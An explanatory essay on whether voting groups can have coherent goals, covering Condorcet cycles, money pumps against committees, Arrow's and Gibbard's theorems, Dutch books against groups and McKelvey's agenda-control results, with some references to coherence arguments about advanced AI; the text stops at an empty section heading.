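# Whether committees, legislatures and boards can have consistent goals: voting paradoxes and tests of coherence

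## What it means for a group to have consistent goals

A group agent is an organised group that forms judgments and preferences of its own and acts on them. Companies, courts, churches, universities and states are the usual examples, and people speak of them much as they speak of a person, saying for instance that Microsoft intends to raise its profits. Arguments about how an agent with a goal will behave usually assume that its preferences and beliefs are consistent. That is a fair first approximation for one person, but a group that decides by voting can be inconsistent even when every member is consistent, as the French thinker Nicolas de Condorcet showed in 1785. His discovery was almost forgotten until the economists Duncan Black and Kenneth Arrow returned to the problem around 1950. Their work revived social choice theory, the study of how individual votes, preferences or judgments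 combine into collective ones.

### Why people say that firms and states want things

Lawyers have the most practical reason to treat a group as an agent. A corporation can owe money or break a contract, and its obligations are distinct from those of its shareholders and staff. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) treats the corporation as the standard case of collective legal agency. It distinguishes this from collective moral agency, which is more contentious, and gives the example of the debate over whether the German people could bear responsibility for the atrocities of the Second World War.

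Economists speak this way because it makes behaviour easier to explain. The theory of the firm treats a company as one decision maker, and scholars of international relations have modelled the Cold War as a two-player game between the United States and the Soviet Union. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, remarks that a profit-maximising firm may fit the textbook picture of a self-interested maximiser better than any human does.

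List, a philosopher, thinks talk of a group's goals is more than shorthand for what managers or citizens want. He counts something as an agent if it has beliefs about how things are, has goals for how it would like them to be, and can act on those beliefs to pursue those goals. His argument that some groups are agents has two premises. The first is that social scientists cannot make sense of what certain organised groups do without ascribing beliefs and goals to them. The second is that if an explanation cannot do without some property, that is a provisional reason to think the property is real. Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields for the same reason. The argument does not apply to pedestrians who happen to be on the same street, or even to workers on strike, because an observer can explain what they do by looking at the individuals. It can still apply to a group whose members quarrel,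 as long as the observer needs the group's goals to explain the group's behaviour.

Economists assume from the start that the firm in their model has a consistent goal. If the model predicts prices well, that is some evidence that the firm acts as though it had the goal, but very little evidence about whether its directors, voting on one question after another, would produce a consistent set of preferences.

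Philip Pettit, who developed the theory with List, thinks a group agent must do more than act jointly. In Pettit's *Five elements of group agency* (2023), some strangers on a beach form a human chain to save a drowning child. They succeed together, but nothing determines what they would have done as a group if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. A corporation or a church has procedures that determine this. It can adjust its beliefs and plans as circumstances vary, even as its personnel change, and it can make and honour commitments.

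A group's goals can also be judged from its behaviour alone. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) ascribe agency to a group when they can successfully predict what it does by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. They use this test to measure how far different voting rules turn a set of voters into one agent. Anything, even a stone, can be described as an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, and this description is never wrong because it predicts nothing. To exclude such cases, they call an agent non-trivial only if its way of deciding changes in response to at least one change in its surroundings.

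### Preference, transitivity and completeness

Here, preferring A to B means being disposed to choose A when both are available. The natural reading for a group that votes is that it prefers A to B when a majority of its members do.

Completeness means that for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent violates completeness if it has no view on how two options compare, which is different from considering them equally good. Transitivity means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Social choice theorists assume that each individual satisfies both conditions, so each can rank the options from best to worst, with ties allowed.

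Such a list describes an agent at one moment. Consistency over time is a further requirement. Suppose a board votes in January to build a factory in two stages, then votes against the second stage in June, although costs and sales have turned out as forecast. The board is time-inconsistent because it departed from its plan without learning anything unforeseen. If sales had collapsed, the same vote would be an ordinary change of mind. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of a company that goes through three chief executives with different evaluations of everything, trying to expand into textiles one week and cutting everything outside its central business the next. Even if each executive is perfectly consistent, the company wastes a great deal of effort. "Coherence" is the general word for consistency of an agent's preferences,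 beliefs and plans with one another and over time.

### From coherence to goals

The usual reason to care whether preferences are coherent is that incoherence leaves an agent worse off by its own standards. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives the example of Alice, who has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then trades one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than she started with and no more oranges. However much she values an orange, she would have done better not to trade. She gave four apples for each orange and then accepted two or three, and no single exchange rate between apples and oranges can make sense of all her trades. Circular preferences lead to the same kind of loss, through a series of trades known as a money pump.

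An agent that never accepts a sure loss of this sort must be trading at consistent rates, so we can describe it by a utility function. This is a rule u that gives every outcome a number, so that u(A) is greater than u(B) exactly when the agent prefers A to B. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent behaves as if it multiplied the number for each outcome by its probability, added up the results and chose the option with the highest total, called its expected utility. An observer who knows the function can predict the agent's choices by finding the option that scores highest. Choosing in this predictable way is a large part of what people mean when they say that someone is pursuing a goal. Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* sets out a version of this argument for artificial general intelligence, which concludes that we should expect such systems to behave as if they were maximising expected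 utility.

The argument implies nothing about what the agent values. It also doesn't require the agent to have numbers in its head, since it concerns only outward behaviour. Philosophers dispute several of its steps, and Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* argues that no theorem establishes the conclusion without further, doubtful assumptions.

A group's preferences can form a cycle, and then no utility function u can represent them. If the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the function would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which would make u(A) greater than itself. The argument from coherence then gives no reason to treat the group as pursuing a goal, although the group might still pursue one in some looser sense.

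### Condorcet's example

A committee of three might have to choose between three sites for a new laboratory, A, B and C. Each member has a complete and transitive ranking of the sites.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | A | B | C |
| Member 2 | B | C | A |
| Member 3 | C | A | B |

Now let the committee compare the sites two at a time.

| Comparison | Members in favour of the winner | Result |
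|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 and 3 | A wins, 2 to 1 |
| B against C | 1 and 2 | B wins, 2 to 1 |
| C against A | 2 and 3 | C wins, 2 to 1 |

Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is called a majority cycle. The committee's preferences are complete, because every comparison has a winner, but they are not transitive. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* points out, each member can pick the top option in his or her own ranking, but the committee has no top option. Whichever site it chooses, two of the three members would both prefer a particular alternative.

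The cycle arises because a different pair of members makes up the majority each time, not because anyone changed their mind or miscounted. No member belongs to all three majorities, since a person who agreed with all three results would have circular preferences. Because of the cycle, the order of voting can decide the outcome. If the committee first compares A with B and then puts the winner against C, C wins. If it starts with B against C and then puts the winner against A, A wins.

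With three members and three options, there are 216 possible combinations of strict rankings, and 12 of them, or one in eighteen, produce a cycle like the one in the example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* reports that this share rises with the number of voters and the number of options. If every combination were equally likely, cycles should be probable in large electorates. But real voters don't choose their rankings at random, and even small systematic departures from that assumption can make cycles much rarer. Other voting rules have problems too. Arrow later proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options satisfies a short list of conditions that look reasonable.

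### Condorcet winners and preferences on one dimension

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. Condorcet's committee has none. Black showed in 1948 that a committee with an odd number of members always has one if the options can be arranged on a line so that each member likes them less the farther they are, in either direction, from that member's favorite.

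Tax rates are the standard example of single-peaked preferences. Each member has a favourite rate and likes other rates less the further they are from it in either direction, so a graph of the member's preferences rises to one peak and then falls. If five members favour rates of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent, 30 beats any higher rate with the votes of the members at 10, 20 and 30, and any lower rate with the votes of those at 30, 40 and 50. The favourite of the median member, the one in the middle, therefore beats every other rate. With an even number of members, there may be a small range of unbeaten options, but cycles still cannot occur.

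This result does not apply to Condorcet's committee, because its three sites cannot be arranged on a line that suits all the members. On such a line, no member may rank the middle option last. But member 1 ranks C last, member 2 ranks A last and member 3 ranks B last, so no site can go in the middle. If member 3 swapped A and B, ranking C over B over A, the sites could be lined up as A, B, C, and B would beat both of the others.

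Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, draws a stronger conclusion for members who always prefer whichever of two options is closer to their favourite. The majority preference between any two options is then exactly the median member's, and the other members "in effect disappear from view". Such a committee passes the tests of completeness and transitivity, and an outsider could predict its votes by treating it as one person. But its goal may not be its own in any interesting sense, since it matches the goal of whichever member is in the middle. An election or a resignation can put someone else there, so the result does not guarantee consistency over time.

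Requiring the options to lie on a single line is also demanding. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, point out that Black's result no longer holds when the candidates in an election differ on two or more dimensions. A budget committee already faces two dimensions if it must settle both the total and its division between two departments.

### Where the evidence comes from

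Theorems establish what can or cannot happen under stated assumptions. They do not show how often it happens in actual committees unless someone also assumes which preferences people hold, and the estimates for random rankings show how much the answer depends on that assumption. Laboratory experiments partly fill this gap, because an experimenter can pay each member a different amount for each outcome and so knows fairly well what the members want before they vote. But the experiments are artificial, since the experimenter has often designed the conflict that the group has to resolve.

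Ranked ballots, and surveys in which people rate every party, record the preferences people bring to a vote. Researchers can use them to work out which of two options a majority prefers, even if the two were never put to a vote against each other. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, did this with ratings on an eleven-point scale from 253 elections in 59 countries. Such data are the best guide to how often majority preferences in large electorates form cycles. They are a poorer guide to group agency, because respondents rate a list that somebody else drew up, at one moment, and an electorate does not carry out plans as a board does.

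Parliaments act on their votes and keep records, but the records cover only motions that were put to a vote, and members may vote against their real preferences to influence a later vote. A historian who claims to have found a cycle usually has to infer at least one of the majorities, so the claim is open to dispute. Court decisions test something slightly different, the consistency of judgments. Because judges publish their reasons, a reader can count the majority behind each reason and behind the result, though the count may depend on how the reader divides the case into questions.

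Firms are harder to observe because they seldom publish how directors voted, and many of their decisions never come to a vote. A consistent record may therefore owe more to a chief executive's authority than to agreement on the board. Expert judgment partly makes up for the missing records. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* says that corporations do not meet the conditions of the coherence theorems, and mentions executives who pass up gains for the company because they fear personal liability. That mechanism is plausible, but the article does not measure how often it occurs.

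## Theorems on collective preference: money pumps and Arrow's impossibility result

### A money pump against a committee

Suppose the committee in Condorcet's example already owns site A. A dealer offers to exchange A for C, then C for B, and then B for A, charging $1,000 each time. The committee pays from common funds, and the fee is too small to change any member's view of which site is better. If the members vote on each offer as it comes, a majority accepts each one.

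| Exchange | In favour | Against | Fees paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for C | 2 and 3 | 1 | $1,000 |
| C for B | 1 and 2 | 3 | $2,000 |
| B for A | 1 and 3 | 2 | $3,000 |

Each member has voted yes twice and no once. The committee has its old site back but is $3,000 poorer, which all three members consider worse than where they started. The dealer could not have exploited any member alone, because only the majority's preferences violate transitivity, the condition that a money pump tests.

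Such a loss proves little if the dealer knew something the committee did not. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, therefore counts a pump as successful only if the agent knows every offer in advance and still pays for something it could have kept for free. This committee voted on each offer as though no others would follow.

### A committee that looks ahead

If the members know one another's rankings, and know that the dealer will make these three offers and leave as soon as they refuse one, they can reason backward from the end. If the committee ever holds B, members 1 and 3 will vote to exchange it for A. The second offer is therefore a choice between keeping C, with one fee paid, and ending up with A, with three fees paid. Members 2 and 3 prefer C and refuse. Member 2 votes against exchanging C for B, their favourite site, because the committee would not keep B. The first offer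 is then a choice between C for one fee and A for none, and members 2 and 3 vote to accept it.

The committee pays once and stops at C, which a majority prefers to the old site, so it has made an ordinary purchase. Voting based on where later votes will lead is called sophisticated voting, while sincere voting means choosing the option one prefers at each step. Here, sophisticated voting is enough to stop the money pump.

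Looking ahead is not enough to protect the committee from a more persistent dealer. Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014) describes a scheme by the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz in which the dealer makes exactly three offers and repeats any that the agent turns down. A majority of the committee will accept the last offer, whatever the committee holds by then. If the committee accepts the first offer and holds C, accepting the second leads to A and refusing it leads to B, so members 1 and 3 vote to accept. If it refuses the first offer and still holds A, accepting the second leads to B and refusing it leads to C, so members 1 and 2 vote to accept. The first vote is therefore between A with three fees paid and B with two. Members 1 and 3 choose A, so the committee knowingly pays three fees to end up where it started.

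Critics of this method, called backward induction, point out that it requires the members to predict how they would vote after refusing the first offer, and to assume they would vote sensibly, even though the same reasoning implies that refusing would have been a mistake. Having just made one mistake, the members may have good reason to doubt their next decision.

Gustafsson avoids this problem with a pump in which the dealer asks for the fee first. The committee holds A, and the dealer asks for a fee to leave without offering a trade. If the committee refuses, the dealer offers to swap A for B without charge, and leaves if the committee accepts. If it refuses again, the dealer offers to swap A for C. The committee would accept C in the last round, so in the second round it would be choosing between B and C and would take B. In the first round it is therefore choosing between A minus the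 fee and B, and members 1 and 3 vote to pay. The sensible vote at each stage ends the dealing, so the members do not have to predict what they would do after a mistake.

They have now paid to keep a site they already owned. All three would rather have kept it for nothing, which they could have done by binding themselves to refuse every offer. But the binding rule would have to be one that a simple majority cannot repeal, since members 2 and 3 would want to repeal it once the dealer offered C.

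Dougherty's own scheme does not rely on prediction. The agent begins with one of each item, and its preference between any two items is the same however many of each it has. For example, a museum committee might own one painting by each of three artists, A, B and C, and rank the artists as Condorcet's committee ranks the sites. A dealer offers to replace its A with a second C for a fee, then one C with a B, then one B with an A. Members 2 and 3 gain from the first exchange whether or not the other two exchanges happen, and the majorities that favor the later exchanges gain from them in the same way. The museum ends up with its original collection, less the fee. Dougherty concedes that the scheme does not work for mutually exclusive alternatives, such as sites for a single laboratory. It also fails if accepting one exchange makes the agent more likely to accept the next.

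### Whether the loss shows irrationality

The improved pumps are a fairly convincing argument that circular preferences are irrational in one person. Whether they also show that a committee is irrational depends on what the loss is meant to prove. Levy, in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, treats exploitation as at most a symptom of irrationality and quotes a remark by the philosopher David Lewis about betting. Lewis thought that an agent open to a guaranteed loss holds two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction, which is irrational whether or not anyone profits from it. In a committee, different people hold the opposing opinions. Member 1 thinks A is better than C, and members 2 and 3 think the reverse. Their disagreement is a contradiction only if the committee has opinions of its own. So the pump cannot show that a committee is an irrational agent unless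 there is already some reason to regard it as an agent.

It does show that the members have ended up with a Pareto-dominated outcome. They have reason to mind this, because there is another available outcome that every member prefers.

In *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988) defend intransitive choice in some circumstances, and group decisions are one of their main cases. They accept that cycles are a nuisance, but argue that a society may have good ethical or political reasons to decide by majority and that other procedures have drawbacks too. They see the cycle as a property of the procedure, since societies "can hardly be said to have preferences at all".

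Bar-Hillel and Margalit make a partial exception for groups that act as a proxy for one individual, such as a panel of doctors choosing a treatment for one patient, or a board of directors setting policy with only the company's finances in mind. Because such a group serves one set of interests, they suggest that its choices ought perhaps to meet the standards for individuals. The exception seems right, and it matters for firms. If directors vote on which of three factories, A, B and C, would earn the most, a cycle would prove that at least one of the majorities was mistaken, because A cannot earn more than B, B more than C and C more than A. A cycle would not prove this if the members simply wanted different things, as voters in a town might.

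### Arrow's theorem

A committee that wants to avoid cycles might look for a better rule than majority voting. *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, the article in which Arrow first published his theorem in 1950, begins with Condorcet's cycle and asks whether some other way of combining individual tastes would lead the community to behave rationally. Arrow considered rules that take in a ranking from each member and produce one ranking for the group. In the version that is now standard, he required the following:

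- The rule works for every possible combination of complete and transitive individual rankings, so it can't rely on the members' having similar views (unrestricted domain).
- The group's ranking is also complete and transitive (collective rationality).
- If every member prefers A to B, the group prefers A to B (the Pareto condition).
- The group's ranking of A against B depends only on how the members rank A against B. Their views of C make no difference (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
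- There is no member whose preferences the group adopts on every pair of options, whatever the others think (non-dictatorship).

Arrow proved that for two or more members and three or more options, no rule satisfies all five.

Majority voting meets every condition except collective rationality. Point systems violate independence instead. Suppose that members give two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. Three members rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. B gets 7 points, A gets 6 and C gets 2. If the last two members change their ranking to B, A, C, A gets 8 points and B still has 7. A now beats B, although nobody has changed their mind about which of the two is better. A rule that lets one person decide everything meets every condition except non-dictatorship. "Dictator" is a technical term here, and it would cover a chief executive with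 full legal authority to overrule everyone else.

The proof uses decisive sets of members. A set is decisive if the group prefers one option to another whenever everyone in the set does, whatever the other members prefer. The whole membership is decisive by the Pareto condition. Arrow's conditions make it possible to shrink this decisive set to one person.

The first step is to show that a set of voters who can decide one pair of options can decide every pair. Suppose that some set of voters gets A ranked above B even though everyone else prefers B to A. Let the members of the set rank A over B over C, and let everyone else put B first. The group prefers A to B by assumption and B to C because everyone does, so by transitivity it prefers A to C. The voters outside the set could have ranked A and C either way, so by independence the set gets A ranked above C whatever the others think. Similar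 arguments cover the remaining pairs.

The second step splits a decisive set into two parts and gives them the rankings from Condorcet's example. The first part ranks A over B over C, the second part ranks B over C over A, and everyone outside the set ranks C over A over B. Both parts prefer B to C, so the group does too. If the group also prefers B to A, it agrees with the second part against everyone else. If it does not, then it ranks A at least as high as B, and since it prefers B to C, it must prefer A to C. Only the first part has that preference. Either way, the group has sided with one part against all the other members, so by the first step that part is decisive on every pair of options. Repeating the split eventually leaves one person, who is a dictator.

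Arrow's theorem applies to rules that must handle every possible combination of rankings, so it does not conflict with Black's result about single-peaked preferences. It also does not cover rules that take account of how strongly each member feels, because it is about rules that use only rankings, which do not contain that information.

### Weaker forms of consistency

A group may not need full transitivity. In 1969 the philosopher Allan Gibbard examined what follows if only strict preference has to be transitive. The group may then be indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, and still prefer A to C. The second step of the proof fails under this weaker requirement, because it combined "A is at least as good as B" with "B is better than C".

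Arrow's other conditions still concentrate power, because the overlap of any two decisive sets is also decisive. Suppose the members who belong to both sets rank A over B over C. The other members of the first set prefer A to B, the other members of the second prefer B to C, and everyone outside the overlap prefers C to A. The first set makes the group prefer A to B and the second makes it prefer B to C, so the group prefers A to C, even though only the members in the overlap do. Taking overlaps repeatedly leads to a smallest decisive set, which Gibbard called an oligarchy. Its members impose their view when they agree, and any one of them who prefers one option to another can stop the group from preferring the reverse.

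By the same argument, the simple majorities in a committee of three cannot all be decisive. The majority formed by members 1 and 2 and the one formed by 1 and 3 share only member 1, who is not in the majority formed by 2 and 3.

An oligarchy can include every member of the group. No one is then a dictator, but the group prefers A to B only when all its members do, and it treats every disagreement as a tie.

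A still weaker requirement is that the group's strict preferences not form a cycle. Julian Blau and Rajat Deb showed in 1977 that this requirement typically leaves at least one member with a veto. Their result assumes that the rule satisfies independence, that it treats all options alike, that extra support never harms an option, and that there are at least as many options as members. If nobody has a veto, the group overrules each member in some case, and these assumptions then imply that the other members, acting together, can overrule that member on any pair of options. Suppose, as in Condorcet's example, that every member ranks the options in the order of the same list, but each starts one place further down than the previous member and returns to the top after reaching the end. For each option, all members but one prefer it to the next on the list, and all but one prefer the last option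 to the first, so the group's preferences form a cycle.

Large committees choosing among few options can avoid cycles without giving any single member a veto. With three options, a committee that adopts a change only with more than two-thirds of the votes cannot have a cycle, because any three majorities of that size share at least one member, and the majorities behind a cycle have no member in common. A committee of nine needs seven votes under this rule, so no member can block a change alone. A committee of three needs all three votes, so every member can. As the number of options grows, the share of votes needed to rule out every cycle rises towards unanimity.

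### Unanimity and incomplete preferences

Suppose the laboratory committee will give up its current site only if all three members agree. If it holds A, member 1 vetoes a move to C, and members 1 and 3 veto a move to B. The dealer makes no money, because every exchange the committee accepts must leave every member better off, and so no series of accepted exchanges can return it to its original site with less money.

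The committee now has no preference between A and B, and its preferences are incomplete. Gustafsson proposes a practical way to tell this from indifference. If an agent is indifferent between two options, a small improvement to one should make the agent prefer it. But if this committee holds B and the dealer offers A plus $1,000, member 2 still votes no, so the committee is not indifferent.

The drawback of this safety is that the committee keeps whichever option it starts with. The same three people would keep either A or B, depending on which they had first. An observer would therefore need to know the group's history as well as its members' preferences to predict what it will do.

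John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, once argued on such grounds that a system can lack a utility function and still be impossible to exploit. His main example was financial markets, because each trader can decline any trade. He suggested that a committee whose members hold vetoes was often a better model of such a system than a single maximiser. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell retract this and argue that the committee's members have an incentive to give up some of their vetoes.

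Their example is two people, John and David, who share a pizza. Both like sausage best and plain cheese least. In between, John prefers pepperoni to mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni to mushroom. They receive a few random offers to replace the pizza they have, and either can refuse. Although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, they cannot get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, because John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni.

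If each gives up that veto, the pair has a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. One person could lose by this agreement if one of the two exchanges came up much more often than the other. To prevent this, they randomise whether each concession takes effect, with the odds set so that they expect to get anchovy exactly as often as before. The only expected change is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom, which benefits both. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that groups of this kind tend to turn into a single utility maximiser.

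They offer this as an intuitive argument and list its weak points. John and David must expect the same offers, and they must think ahead when they sign the agreement even though they judge each later exchange on its own. Bargaining over the terms can also break down. More basically, the agreement works because both people rank two of the toppings in the same order. The laboratory committee has no such pair among its three sites, so it has nothing to gain from a contract unless its members include money or other decisions in the bargain.

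### Buchanan's objection

The economist James Buchanan thought it was a mistake to look for rationality in groups. In 1954 he wrote that voting and the market rest on a "philosophy of individualism which presumes no social utility" (reprinted in Donald Boudreaux's 2017 blog post *Quotation of the Day…*). On this view, individuals have goals and can be more or less rational in pursuing them, but a vote is a procedure they use, and calling its results irrational makes no more sense than calling the results of an auction irrational. *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter of Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's 1962 book on constitutions, takes the same position and treats the individual participant as the only real decision-maker.

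Buchanan even saw some good in cycles. If the majority's ranking were consistent, the same minority might always lose. When majorities shift, decisions remain provisional, and the losers can hope to form a different majority next time.

Arrow (1963) replied, in notes added to the second edition of *Social Choice and Individual Values*, that he had not simply applied a standard for individuals to society. He argued that transitivity matters because it makes the final choice independent of the path the group takes to it. Without transitivity, a democracy may fail to adapt when circumstances change, and may keep an arrangement only because it was adopted first.

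This is a good answer, and it does not require the group to have a mind. If the order of the offers determines which site the committee owns, the members' wishes do not, and they can reasonably complain. But this may not justify requiring full transitivity, because Charles Plott showed in 1973 that a weaker condition can make a choice independent of the path. The rules that achieve this still lead to oligarchies of the kind Gibbard described.

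Arrow's reply also doesn't fully answer Buchanan's objection. It gives citizens a reason to want consistent procedures, but this is not a reason to believe that the state or the committee has goals. Anyone who wants to predict a group's behaviour from the theory of rational agents needs the claim that the group has goals.

### Bets against a group

The same question arises for beliefs. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent considers individually fair but that together guarantee it a loss. Philosophers use such bets to argue that a rational agent's degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability. In *Bets on Hats*, Bovens and Rabinowicz (2011) tried to construct a Dutch book against a group whose members are all rational, share their money and want only to increase it.

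Three people in the dark put on hats, each black or white according to a fair coin toss. The hats are not all the same colour in six of the eight possible combinations, so everyone gives that proposition a probability of three-quarters. A bookmaker sells the group a bet for $3 that pays $4 if the proposition is true. Then the lights go on, and each person sees the other two hats. At least one of them must see two hats of the same colour, and that person now gives the proposition a probability of one-half. The bookmaker offers to buy the bet back for $2. If anyone sells, the bookmaker makes $1 whatever the colours are, without knowing more than the group.

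Bovens and Rabinowicz then found that the scheme does not work. Suppose Alice sees two hats of the same colour. If her own hat is different, each of the others sees one black hat and one white one, and knows that the bet will pay out. They will not sell, so if Alice does, she alone causes the group to collect $2 and pay $4. If all three hats match, the others are in the same position as Alice and can make the sale without her. If she expects them to sell whenever they see matching hats, she does better not to sell. The group then has an even chance of gaining $2 and otherwise makes no bet, whereas if she sells, it has an even chance of gaining or losing $2.

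If everyone reasons like this, however, nobody sells and the group may miss a gain. Bovens and Rabinowicz therefore treat the situation as a game among the three. They show that it is not stable for all three to sell whenever they see matching hats, because any one of them could improve the group's prospects by holding back. It is stable for everyone always to hold back, even if the players occasionally make mistakes. Other stable arrangements exist, but the bookmaker can no longer count on finding a seller.

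A cruder scheme does work. Suppose a husband thinks a horse has a 70 per cent chance of winning, his wife thinks it has a 40 per cent chance, and each can bet with their joint savings. A bookmaker sells the husband a $10 bet on the horse for $6 and buys the same bet from the wife for $5. Both think they have made a good bargain, but the couple is certain to lose $1. Bovens and Rabinowicz find no strategic escape here, because only one of the two would want to sell. Each spouse's beliefs may be consistent, but the couple has no single estimate of the horse's chances to act on. They could prevent the loss without agreeing about the horse, by letting only one of them place bets or by checking with each other first.

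## Theorems on voting over several issues and the power of the agenda setter

A legislature writing a budget has far more options than the three sites Condorcet's committee had to choose from, and one proposal can change several parts of the budget at once. Political scientists usually study such choices with the spatial model, which treats each policy as a point and each issue as a dimension. A budget for roads and schools is a point on a plane, with road spending on one axis and school spending on the other. Every voter has an ideal point, the policy they like best, and in the simplest version prefers whichever of two policies is nearer to it. Each voter's preferences are therefore complete and transitive, but with two or more issues the majority's preferences are almost never transitive. This can give great power to the agenda setter, the person who decides which proposals come to a vote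 and in what order.

### Plott's symmetry condition

On a single issue, the median member's ideal point beats every other policy. In 1967 Charles Plott worked out when such a policy exists on several issues. Suppose the number of voters is odd and no two share an ideal point. A policy is unbeaten only if it is one voter's ideal point and the other voters can be paired so that the policy lies on a straight line between the two ideal points in each pair. Any change moves the policy farther from at least one member of each pair and from the voter in the middle, so a majority opposes it.

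Real preferences will hardly ever line up like this. Three voters meet the condition only if their ideal points lie on one line. Five voters meet it only if four of their ideal points lie in pairs on two lines that cross at the fifth. If one of those four points moves slightly off its line, the majority no longer has a stable choice. Kramer (1973), in *On a Class of Equilibrium Conditions for Majority Rule*, examined other conditions proposed for avoiding cycles and found that, over several issues, even modest differences of taste violate them, and that for most purposes they are probably not much less demanding than complete unanimity.

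### McKelvey's theorem

The economist Gordon Tullock doubted that this mattered, arguing in 1967 that any cycles would stay within a small region of similar policies. As Law & Liberty's *Federalist 10 and the Chaos Theorem, Part I* recounts, he relied on illustrations rather than a proof, and his article prompted the political scientist Richard McKelvey to look for one. In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, McKelvey (1976) proved nearly the opposite, that if every policy can be beaten by some other in a majority vote, a chain of such votes leads from any policy to any other.

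That proof assumed that voters always prefer the policy nearer their ideal. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey 1979) extended the result to almost any continuous preferences, provided that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. The chain of majority votes can even end at a Pareto-dominated outcome.

Three voters are enough to show how. Let their ideal points be (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 3), and let the status quo be (2, 1), inside the triangle they form. The table gives the squared distance from each voter's ideal point to each policy, so a voter approves a change when the number in that voter's column falls.

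| Policy | Voter 1, at (0, 0) | Voter 2, at (4, 0) | Voter 3, at (2, 3) | Approved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), the status quo | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.00 | |
| (0.2, 2.2) | 4.88 | 19.28 | 3.88 | 1 and 3 |
| (3.4, 4.3) | 30.05 | 18.85 | 3.65 | 2 and 3 |
| (3.4, −4.2) | 29.20 | 18.00 | 53.80 | 1 and 2 |

Each time, two voters gain a little and the third loses a great deal. This can happen because the result of a majority vote depends on the number of supporters, not on the size of the gains and losses. After three votes, all the voters are much worse off than at the start. A motion to return to (2, 1) would pass unanimously, completing the cycle, but the agenda setter need not allow that motion.

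The general proof is similar. Unless Plott's condition holds, every policy loses to some other policy that is farther from the centre of the voters' ideal points. An agenda setter can therefore move the policy outward, one vote at a time, until it is so far out that a majority prefers the setter's target.

Norman Schofield's 1978 theorem concerns where a majority can move policy continuously, whereas McKelvey's setter can jump from one side of the plane to the other, as in the last step of the example. With two issues, a continuous path stays essentially within the Pareto set, the policies that are not Pareto-dominated (the triangle in the example). With three or more issues, even a continuous path can generally lead anywhere. Miller notes that people often confuse the two theorems.

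Both became known as "chaos theorems". Law & Liberty points out that they do not show that majority decisions wander at random, though many readers thought they did. McKelvey proved that a path to any outcome exists, and that a setter who knows the voters' preferences could lead them along it if they always vote sincerely, but he did not prove that anyone will. A setter has no reason to pick (3.4, −4.2) unless she likes it, and if she does, the outcome is quite predictable.

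### The yolk

How easily a setter can move the voters depends on how close their ideal points come to meeting Plott's condition. Theorists measure this with median lines, which have no more than half of the ideal points on either side. When a proposal would move the policy in some direction, a majority wants to move towards the median line at right angles to that direction. They will accept an overshoot as long as the new policy is closer to the line than the old one was. A policy can therefore lose only to points between itself and its mirror image in some median line.

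If all the median lines cross at one point, no policy beats that point, and Plott's condition holds. Otherwise the lines tend to pass through a fairly small central region. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line, and its radius, r, measures how far the voters are from having a stable choice. Every median line passes within r of the yolk's centre, so reflecting a policy across one can put it at most 2r farther from the centre. A single vote therefore cannot move the policy more than 2r farther out.

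For three voters, the yolk is the largest circle that fits inside the triangle formed by their ideal points. In the example, its centre is at about (2, 1.07) and its radius is about 1.07. The status quo is almost exactly at the centre, and three votes could move the policy at most about 6.5 units away. The path in the table ends about 5.5 units away. If voter 3's ideal point were (2, 0.1) instead of (2, 3), Plott's condition would still fail and McKelvey's theorem would still apply, but the radius would be only about 0.05 and the setter would need more than forty votes to move the policy as far.

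Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, use this geometry to argue that majority rule pulls policy strongly towards the centre. A setter needs at most two votes to reach any policy nearer the centre than the status quo. Moving policy outward takes many votes, with larger and larger swings back and forth across the space. Even an informal norm against drastic proposals makes this much harder. If r is 1 and no proposal may differ from the current policy by more than 6 units, a setter can move a policy that is 10 units from the centre outward less than a third as fast as the 2r limit would allow. At 30 units, the rate falls to a tenth of that limit.

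Parliamentary procedure may restrict the setter further. If the final vote has to include the status quo, as in the usual Anglo-American procedure, the winner must be something a majority prefers to the status quo. The setter in the example could then never obtain (3.4, −4.2), because all three voters like it less than the status quo.

These results would matter little if the yolk were usually large. In Miller's simulations, which draw ideal points at random, the yolk's radius with several hundred voters is about a quarter of its radius in most small groups. But polarisation can make the yolk much larger. Miller's example is a chamber of 435 members, resembling the United States House of Representatives, split into clusters of 218 and 217. Its yolk lies against the inner edge of the majority cluster and would move to the other side if one member crossed over. Such a chamber could look quite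 consistent within a session and then change direction after a single by-election.

### Sophisticated voting and the uncovered set

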